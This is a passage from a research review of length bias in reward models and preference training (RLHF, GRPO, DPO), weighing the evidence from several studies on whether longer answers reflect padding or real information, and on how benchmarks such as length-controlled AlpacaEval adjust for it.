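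They conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, may dominate training. But any reward model that scores mainly by length, however it learned to do so, would show part of this pattern, because it would be confidently right when the longer answer is the chosen one and confidently wrong otherwise. The pattern is therefore good evidence that these models relied on length, but weaker evidence that a few easy pairs taught them to.

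Two further results suggest that the length gap in the data isn't the only cause. Balancing the RLCD pairs by length lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easiest RLCD pairs, the confidences on the remaining pairs bunched even closer to zero, so removing them didn't make the model rely on better features. This fits the omitted-variable account of length bias.

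### Newer reward models and rewritten answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by changing the length of an answer while keeping its conclusion the same. One was a DeBERTa model from 2023. The other four, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, were much newer and near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones.

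The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then asked Llama to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times its length, with more explanation and context, and the rewrites averaged 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against the original correct one, and then against the verbose one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher.

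| Reward model | Original correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa reward model shows the common bias towards longer answers. It scored correct solutions of ordinary length above incorrect ones no more often than chance, but did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was also much longer.

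The four newer models did 7.5 to 25 points worse when the correct solution was verbose, more often giving a higher score to a wrong solution less than half as long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity and seem to have introduced a preference for brevity.

Rewriting solutions is a stronger test of cause than measuring a correlation, because the question and the intended answer stay the same. But a rewrite changes more than length. An 8-billion-parameter model may introduce an error while adding 300 words of explanation, and the procedure checks solutions only before they are rewritten. A reward model might also be right to give a padded solution a lower score. Fein and colleagues allow for this by asking only that verbosity alone not push a correct answer below an incorrect one.

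The last column of the table helps narrow down the cause. Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal state after it had processed a solution, which is a long list of numbers. They averaged these states over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, $p$, along which the two kinds of solution differ. They then removed that direction from the state $h$ of every new answer before the model turned it into a reward:

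$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

where $p$ has a length of 1. This brought DeBERTa back to near chance on verbose solutions, so its 84% had depended on verbosity and not on mathematics. For three of the four newer models, it recovered most of the lost accuracy, while accuracy on the original solutions hardly changed. The small improvement in Skywork Llama 8B wasn't statistically significant.

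Verbosity therefore seems to explain most of the drop in those three models. However, the researchers built the direction from the same kind of rewritten solutions. If the rewriting model had a clumsy style or made a recurring mistake, the direction would capture that too, and removing the direction would help for a reason unrelated to length.

### The same reward models under different tests

Fein and colleagues also measured correlations between reward and length for these five models. Set beside the rewriting test, they seem to contradict it.

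| Reward model | Correlation across RewardBench 2 | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | Correlation within GSM8K problems | Change in accuracy from the verbose rewrite, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | +34.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | −7.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | −13.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | −11.8 |
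| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | −25.0 |

Every model tends to score longer answers higher in the first column, but only DeBERTa does in the last. Much of the difference comes from pooling, since the RewardBench 2 figures are rank correlations that combine answers to many prompts. The two middle columns compare 64 answers to the same prompt, all written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

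The within-prompt correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. Better reward models can't be the only reason, since DeBERTa clearly favours length in the rewriting test but reaches only 0.17 and 0.30. The correlation also weakens when a model's answers to a prompt vary a lot in quality for reasons unrelated to length, because those differences affect the rewards.

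The within-prompt correlation is the most relevant of these measures for predicting what training will do, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers to a prompt. However, it describes only the answers that one policy currently writes, and those change during training. A rewriting test can cover answers that the policy doesn't yet write. The reward model may score those answers badly, but this has no effect on training if the policy never produces them.

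Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, with and without the length direction. Removing it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%, but changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The newer models' lower scores for verbose rewrites made almost no difference when they chose among solutions that a model had written without being asked to pad.

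### Length growth with a newer reward model

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train two policies, versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts from a public arena where people compare chatbots. The reward came from Skywork Llama 8B, one of the reward models that scored verbose mathematics solutions lower.

The researchers also trained each policy with their own method, GR3, which multiplies the reward $R$ of an answer by a factor that shrinks with its length:

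$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,|y|/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. They evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult requests, where an LLM judge scores the answers without adjusting for length. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

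| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| | GR3 | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| | GR3 | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. With GR3, the answers stayed almost the same length as before training, and the score was slightly higher. Li and colleagues report that GR3 matched GRPO's reward during training, so the extra thousand tokens weren't needed to reach that reward.

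The 8B model improved by 15.6 points with no real change in length, whereas Singhal and colleagues found that on WebGPT the policy gained little reward without writing longer answers. A newer reward model can evidently teach a policy something besides length, even if it also leads to longer answers when length isn't constrained.

After GRPO, the 4B model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 19 points, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 6 points. The Arena-Hard-Auto judge may have favoured the longer answers, or AlpacaEval's length adjustment may have over-penalised answers that had nearly tripled in length. GR3 improved both scores, so at least some of the gain on Arena-Hard-Auto probably reflects better answers.

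In these experiments, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$, which controls the strength of the GR3 factor, to 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as the group's average loses only about 0.13% of its reward compared with an answer of average length. Such a small change can matter because GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies the differences when all the answers score almost the same. The scores were probably close together here, because the researchers passed each reward through a logistic function that flattens out once an answer is clearly better than a reference answer.

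If such a small penalty stopped the growth, the reward model probably preferred long answers only slightly. That would fit its within-prompt correlation of 0.134 on AlpacaEval. Optimisation amplifies small preferences, so a reward model that looks nearly neutral in an audit can still double the length of a policy's answers.

Li and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's length bias, but answers can grow without a learned reward model. They also used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct solutions instead of using a reward model's scores. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the average output grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy was 92.1% both before and after training. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the average output shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens.

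*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites another case, in which answers grew longer during GRPO training with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Criteria that require an answer to include something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Length showed no such relationship with criteria that require leaving something out. A rubric like this rewards length even if nobody involved prefers long answers, because everything added to an answer is another chance to meet a criterion.

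The doubling in the chat experiments could therefore come from a bias in the reward model, from a legitimate preference for more complete answers, or partly from GRPO itself. Repeating the same training with a reward model known to be neutral about length on these prompts would help separate these causes, but Li and colleagues don't report doing this.

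## Do models tuned directly on the pairs write longer answers?

Park and colleagues published the first measurements for DPO in 2024. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and on Reddit TL;DR with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each trained model. Chosen responses in both datasets are only 3 or 4 tokens longer than rejected ones on average, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data, and many had lengths that are rare in the data.

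In a run on HH with $\beta = 0.1$, answers grew to almost twice the length of the supervised model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. Training continued for two epochs, and the answers kept getting longer without winning more often. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned a feature GPT-4 overvalues and then failed to learn subtler ones. When they added a length penalty to the loss, the win rate rose throughout training, which fits that explanation.

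Lu and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on HH with $\beta = 0.05$, and its answers averaged 250 tokens. They capped answers at 256 tokens, so nearly all of the answers must have reached the cap. However, the two DPO answers to HH prompts printed in their paper are both under 50 words. With such a high average, fewer than ten of the 256 test answers could have been that short. Perhaps the model often kept writing after finishing its answer and the printed examples leave out the extra text, in which case the token count would partly measure a failure to stop.

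Larger models have also written longer answers after DPO. Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B on UltraFeedback, and its answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts grew from 262 to 372 tokens. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports longer answers after DPO for the Tülu 2 series, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters.

But when Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same UltraFeedback pairs, its answers stayed about the same length (421 tokens before and 422 after). They suggest that Llama was more stable because its developers had already trained it with RLHF and DPO. Lu and colleagues also used less than half the learning rate for Llama that they used for Tülu, so the two runs differ in more than the starting model.

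### Can so small a gap double the length?

Optimisation amplifies small preferences, so a gap of 4 tokens could produce a much larger change in length. A rough calculation shows how much larger. Suppose that length is the only thing affecting the labels, and that the lengths of two responses to a prompt vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$. If the Bradley–Terry reward is $b$ per token and $b$ is small, the mean length delta will be about

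$$\mu = b\,s^2$$

If lengths follow a bell curve, the best policy's answers are longer by $m = bs^2/\beta$, which here equals $\mu/\beta$. With a mean delta $\mu$ of 3.9 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, answers should grow by 39 tokens.

The lengths in HH don't follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation is almost as large as their mean and their median is well below it, which is roughly what a constant probability of stopping at each token would produce. If the mean before training is $L$, the reward lowers the stopping probability from $1/L$ to about $1/L - b/\beta$. Since $s$ is about equal to $L$ for this shape, $b = \mu/L^2$, and the new mean is

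$$L' = \frac{L}{1 - \mu/(\beta L)}$$

With $L = 78$ tokens, roughly the average in HH, the two versions predict:

| $\beta$ | Mean length, bell curve | Mean length, constant stopping probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 156 |
| 0.05 | 156 | No finite mean |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the second version predicts that answers double in length. At 0.05 it predicts that they grow without limit, and Lu and colleagues' answers did reach the length cap at that setting. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and overstates how much answers to the same prompt differ in length by attributing all the variation in length to those differences. Still, the length gap in HH seems large enough to account for much of what Park and colleagues saw.

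### Extrapolation beyond the data

Park and colleagues explain the doubling differently. They argue that a DPO policy can exploit mistakes in its reward, as an RLHF policy does, even though DPO never scores new answers during training. Their reason is that a DPO policy is by construction the best policy for its own implicit reward, so if it writes overlong answers, that reward must favour them.

That argument is correct but explains little, because saying that the implicit reward favours long answers is close to saying that the policy now writes them more often.

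In the test, the implicit reward rose with length on the policy's own answers but hardly at all on responses from the datasets. Some correlation between implicit reward and length is expected whatever the policy has learned.

The test has another weakness. Park and colleagues ran it only at $\beta = 0.1$, but they included models trained with the length penalty, which wrote much shorter answers and still showed the same correlation on their own answers. If the correlation appears whether or not a model has become verbose, it can't explain why the models trained without the penalty became verbose.

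The lack of correlation within the datasets also doesn't show that the preference for length arose outside them. In the calculation above, $b$ is about 0.0006 per token, so when two HH responses are one standard deviation apart in length, their rewards differ by only 0.05. Other differences between the responses could easily hide an effect that small, but the effect is enough to double the length at $\beta = 0.1$.

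The calculation must still involve some extrapolation, because it assumes that the reward keeps rising in a straight line at lengths the data hardly cover, and the data don't guarantee this. In 2026, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* described a related problem, that DPO and similar methods can lower the total probability of the responses in the dataset, including the chosen ones. That probability has to go to responses outside the dataset, but the training loss doesn't determine whether those are longer, shorter or just worded differently.

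Park and colleagues showed that DPO models write answers longer than those in the data, but they did not show that DPO acquires a new preference for length beyond that range. A better test would be to take answers written by another model, add filler until they are longer than those in the data, and check whether the implicit reward rises.

### Training on only one kind of pair

Lu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss. They trained Tülu 2 13B separately on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response is longer, 27,000 in which it is shorter, and the full set of 61,000 pairs. The table gives the benchmark scores.

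| Training pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | PiQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 40.6 | 37.2 | 81.4 | 55.5 | 33.8 | 49.7 |
| Chosen longer | 41.2 | 37.9 | 81.3 | 55.9 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
| Chosen shorter | 34.5 | 6.0 | 77.1 | 54.9 | 30.5 | 40.6 |
| All pairs | 42.6 | 43.8 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 35.9 | 52.0 |

Lu and colleagues report no output lengths for the two subsets, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the second subset made answers shorter. The scores suggest that it may have, because they fell more on IFEval and GSM8K than on the other three benchmarks, where the model chooses from fixed options. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, and a model that had learned to be very brief would fail many of them. GSM8K needs written working. But a model that wrote garbled text would show much the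 same pattern.

They attribute the collapse to DPO underestimating the reward of short chosen responses and so learning too little from them. But that alone should have left the model near its starting average of 49.7, and it dropped to 40.6. The long rejected responses are a more likely cause. Each of their tokens adds a term that lowers a probability, and on this subset these terms always outnumber the ones that raise a probability. Many of the rejected responses were probably decent text, so training would have pushed the model away from writing well in general.

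The loss affects both how much damage such pairs do and how long the answers are. When Lu and colleagues trained on the same subset with SamPO, which counts equal numbers of tokens from both responses, the average was 49.7 and the IFEval score was 33.9. Liu and colleagues changed the loss and got answers 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's. Neither result shows the stronger claim about the algorithm, that DPO would lengthen answers even if the labels favoured neither long nor short ones.

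The two subsets differ in more than length. GPT-4 scored these answers, and if it tends to favour longer ones, it probably preferred a shorter answer mainly when the longer one had a clear fault. The pairs with shorter chosen answers would then contain different mistakes and larger differences in quality.

### When the chosen response is the shorter one

If the labels decide the direction, a dataset with shorter chosen responses should make answers shorter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They study log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. If length is one of the features and $\theta_L$ is its weight, the gradient of the DPO loss at the start of training is

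$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \theta_L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|y_c| - |y_r|\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first step changes the weight on length with the same sign as the mean length delta. Later steps are harder to predict because the correlation between length and real quality can also raise or lower that weight.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, describe the opposite case, in which the chosen responses were shorter. They wanted a model to recall facts it had recently learned from a set of stories. For each question, the chosen response was a reference answer in a short fixed template, and the rejected response was the model's own attempt. On multiple-choice questions, the chosen responses averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135. On free-text questions, the averages were 73 and 254. The rejected response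 was longer in at least 98% of pairs for each question type.

They repeated the experiment with three models on questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. The table shows how ordinary DPO changed answer length in words, with medians in brackets where available. The first row gives pair lengths for the multiple-choice format, which the test also used.

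| Model and questions | Chosen and rejected, mean | Rejected response longer | Answers before DPO | Answers after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, stories | 61 and 135 | 98% | 28 (11) | 15 (5) |
| Qwen3 8B, dated facts | 3 and 11 | 92% | 7 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, dated facts | 3 and 14 | 100% | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dated facts | 3 and 7 | 57% | 6 (4) | 40 (3) |

In the first three rows, the same loss that lengthened answers in Park and colleagues' work made them shorter. A loss that always pushed towards longer text couldn't do this, so the results are strong evidence that the direction of the length gap between chosen and rejected answers usually determines whether a model's answers get longer or shorter.

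Other training methods also shortened answers, so the shortening doesn't depend on DPO's unequal sums. On the story questions, SamPO, which ignores differences in token count, cut answers to two words, far fewer than DPO did. KTO, which trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs, also cut them to two words. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses in a pair, cut them to 19.

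The last row of the table is only a partial exception. After DPO, 1.9% of that model's answers exceeded 1,000 words, and these answers account for at least 19 words of the 40-word mean. The median answer became slightly shorter. This row also had the weakest length gap, with the rejected response longer in only 57% of pairs.

However, aggressive training can evidently lengthen answers even when nearly every chosen response is the shorter one. When Yamamoto and Kawahara doubled the learning rate on the story questions, the median answer rose from 11 to 35 words, and the mean was 223. Only 64% of the answers still followed the required format, so the model seems to have been breaking down in general.

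The chosen and rejected responses differed in more than length. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and the reasoning in the chosen responses, while the model in training wrote the rejected ones, often in its own format. The chosen responses were meant to be correct, and about a third of the rejected ones were wrong. Every multiple-choice template ended with a line such as "Answer: C.", and the two-word outputs consist of just that line, so the models may have learned the template's ending instead of a general preference for brevity. Nearly half of the training data also came from HH, to guard against forgetting, and this added a weak signal in favor of longer answers.

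### Balanced pairs and the end-of-answer token

Yamamoto and Kawahara's own method, SD-DPO, is a rare case of training with the length gap almost cancelled. In about two thirds of the story pairs, the model's own response was factually correct and differed from the chosen one only in style. SD-DPO swaps the labels on those pairs and gives them about half the weight, so that stylistic differences, including length, should cancel across the dataset. By their figures, the weighted mean delta is about −6 words for multiple-choice questions and −9 for free text. Answers still grew from 28 words to 200.

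This looks like what one would expect if the loss itself favoured length, but SD-DPO doesn't use the ordinary loss. Its loss includes a term that keeps the model's own correct responses, which are long, from becoming less probable. It also leaves the end-of-answer token out of the sums, so the story pairs don't directly teach the model when to stop.

Yamamoto and Kawahara left the end token out of the loss because, in preliminary runs, the model repeated the same sentence up to the length limit. Every chosen response ended with the same template and then the end token, so swapping the labels on most pairs taught the model not to stop after giving its answer. Removing the token from the loss stopped most of this, although 14% of answers at the end of the final run still repeated themselves up to the limit. This is fairly direct evidence that preference training can lengthen answers just by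 changing whether the model stops. It also makes SD-DPO a poor test of whether ordinary DPO lengthens answers on balanced data.

### Changing only the length

Park and colleagues varied $\beta$ but not the pairs. Lu and colleagues changed the sign of the length delta, but this also changed which answers and mistakes the model saw. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, the author, template and accuracy changed along with length. None of them varied the length delta while keeping the responses' content the same.

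Such pairs can be built. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in features such as length, and labelling them at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites two methods from 2025 that construct similar neutral comparisons, one of them for length bias. These methods are meant to remove bias, but researchers could use the same pairs to measure how a length gap causes bias.

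A researcher could take one answer per prompt, add filler to a copy, and train three models on the pairs with DPO: one with the padded copy always chosen, one with it always rejected, and one with random labels. If the labels alone determine whether answers get longer or shorter, the third model's answers should stay about the same length. Repeating the training with 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens of filler would show how much the length difference matters, and whether a few very long chosen answers have more effect than many slightly longer ones.

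## Is the extra length padding or information?

Someone who asks how to take a new medicine needs to know the dose, which foods to avoid and what to do after missing a tablet. An answer that covers all three has to be longer than one that gives only the dose, and a sensible annotator will prefer the fuller answer. If many prompts are like this, a dataset's chosen answers can be much longer than its rejected ones even though every label is sound. A model trained on such data may write more because it has learned to give complete answers, and a developer who removes the length gap may teach it to leave things out.

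It is also unclear who besides readers could judge that they like length too much. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight than any other feature in people's ratings of AI responses. About 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, so the ratings partly reflect what each person wanted. But the 24% includes people who wanted more detail, which padding wouldn't provide.

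Short answers can also leave out things that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines how models answered after learning that a user preferred short answers. The researchers counted how many items critical to the user's decision each answer kept, and how many optional ones. The table gives results for three models, without and with the stated preference.

| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
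|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter, which supports the objection. But DeepSeek's answers kept 89% of the critical items even though its median answer was 71% shorter, so most of the missing words weren't needed for those items. Some of the missing words covered optional items, which a reader might still have wanted.

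### Telling padding from information

If training teaches a model to pad, its answers should get longer without becoming more correct or complete when checked independently, and readers shouldn't prefer them to other answers of the same length. If the extra length is information, longer answers should contain more of what the reader needs, and cutting them should lose some of it. Readers should also prefer them to answers padded to the same length.

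A model that writes longer answers can lose its advantage in a comparison at equal length even if its extra words were informative. For example, readers might prefer a model that answers in 300 useful words to one that answers in 150, but have no preference if both wrote 300 useful words. Losing the advantage therefore points to padding only if the longer answers also do no better on an independent check. If the advantage remains at equal length, the result is easier to interpret because length can't explain it.

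Several results from earlier sections at least partly fit the padding pattern. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians' preferred answers were longer without being safer, and this mismatch between preference and safety ratings held for both short and long case descriptions. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward won about as often as their trained reward models. However, filtering pairs by length can lower mathematics scores, which suggests that the filter removes more than padding.

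### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of content in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. It tends to rise with length. On this account, judges prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information.

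In a test of this, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and these answers won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, although their entropy was similar to that of the ordinary answers. GPT-4 won 16% of comparisons when told to be concise and 66% when told to be detailed.

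This judge evidently didn't reward length alone, but triple copies are much cruder than the padding models usually write. Entropy measures how varied the content is, not whether the reader needs it, so an interesting digression can count as information. The formula is also an assumption, because the experiments show that both parts affect the win rate but not that the parts add together.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer every prompt under each of five word limits. The win rates below again compare these answers with its ordinary ones, which average 364 words. The last column gives length-controlled win rates.

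| Word limits | Average words | Entropy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

From the first row to the last, the word count grows sixfold but entropy rises by only a quarter. In the longest answers, entropy is still rising but the win rate has started to fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent.

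### Comparing answers of similar length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answer with the same GPT-4 answer regardless of the model's answer length. Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, uses the five sets of GPT-4 answers from the table above. It picks the GPT-4 answer from the set whose word range includes the length of the model's answer, so it compares a 250-word answer with one of 200 to 400 words. The match is loose, since a 210-word answer can still be compared with a 390-word one.

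They used both benchmarks to check whether DPO had improved the Tülu 2 models or only lengthened their answers.

| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

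The gain from DPO shrinks when response lengths are matched but stays positive for every model. With 805 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about a percentage point. The shrinkage at any one model size could therefore be chance, but it appears at all three sizes.

The shrinkage looks smaller than it is in percentage points, because the models start from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca. DPO multiplied the 7B model's win rate by 2.3 on AlpacaEval but only by 1.5 on AdapAlpaca. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, 53% to 67% of the gain remains at matched length.

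The remaining gain is good evidence that DPO did more than add padding. AdapAlpaca compares longer answers with stronger reference answers, since GPT-4's answers of 200 to 400 words do much better than its shorter ones. A model that merely padded its answers past 200 words should therefore have won less often than before, but the Tülu models won more often. The comparison can't show whether the improvement was in the added text or in the rest of the answer. It also depends on the quality of GPT-4's answers at each length, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length may change its quality.

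### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for length after the judge has voted, with a logistic regression on its verdicts:

$$p = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{d}{s_d}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. The first difference, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, measures how good the model is compared with the baseline. In the middle term, $d$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than the other. Since $\tanh$ levels off for large differences, an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further.

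To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts. Suppose that $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer and the last term is zero. The regression predicts that the model wins 55% of the time with the length term and 40% without it.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. When GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Rankings on the leaderboard of March 2024 moved as well:

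| Model | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, trained with DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

When the effect of length was removed from the GPT-4 judge's rankings, proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly moved up. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If those voters had liked length as much as the judge did, the correlation should have fallen. The increase therefore suggests that the judge overvalued length compared with people, but it could be chance (p = 0.07).

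The regression assumes that length and quality affect the verdict separately. It estimates $\phi$ by comparing prompts, so if a model wins more often where its answers are longer than the baseline's, the regression attributes the difference to length. It would do this even if the longer answers won because they covered more, and setting the length term to zero would then remove credit for completeness. Dubois and colleagues describe the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption about what people want to know.

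The estimate is also unreliable when few of a model's answers are close to the baseline's in length. To show this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large values of $\phi$ lowered the estimate to 12.2%. A similar problem may partly explain the 36.2% for GPT-4's longest answers in Hu and colleagues' table, since almost all of those must be far longer than the baseline's.

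### Filler and cut-off answers

A more direct approach is to edit the answers, so that the researcher knows whether the extra text adds anything. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik had a model expand one answer to each of 50 prompts without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 to 178 words. Soumik also took 25 comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of the text. The longer answer is therefore mostly filler in the first set and more complete in the second.

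The second column repeats the filler scores given earlier, which run from −1 (always the shorter answer) to +1 (always the longer one). The third column gives the scores when the judge had to rate each answer on five criteria and reason step by step.

| Judge | Preference for length, filler pairs | With criteria and reasoning | Chose the complete answer, cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
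| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Three of the five judges rewarded filler, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly penalised it. One line in the paper's results describes a negative bias in every model, which is inconsistent with these scores. With 50 pairs, the standard error can reach 0.14, so Claude's score may not differ from zero. GPT-4o's and Claude's negative scores also became positive under the more demanding prompt, so a preference for filler depends on the instructions as well as the model.

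All five judges preferred real content more consistently than filler. The cut pairs alone can't show that a judge recognises completeness, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get them all right. That judge would also score +1 on the filler pairs, though, and none of the five came close. However, a cut answer may also be easy to spot because it stops abruptly.

Even in the filler pairs, favouring the longer answer may not be a bias, since some readers may find an extra explanation helpful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a better standard, which compares each preference model's choices with those of a majority of people on pairs of answers made to differ mainly in one feature. By that standard, favouring the longer version is a bias only to the extent that people favour it less. Soumik made a similar comparison for formatting, but not for filler. Two people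 chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

### What people prefer when length is controlled

Hu and colleagues asked 25 researchers and technology professionals to compare GPT-4's answers with the references from both benchmarks. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate from the GPT-4 judge.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | People, ordinary reference | People, similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
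|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
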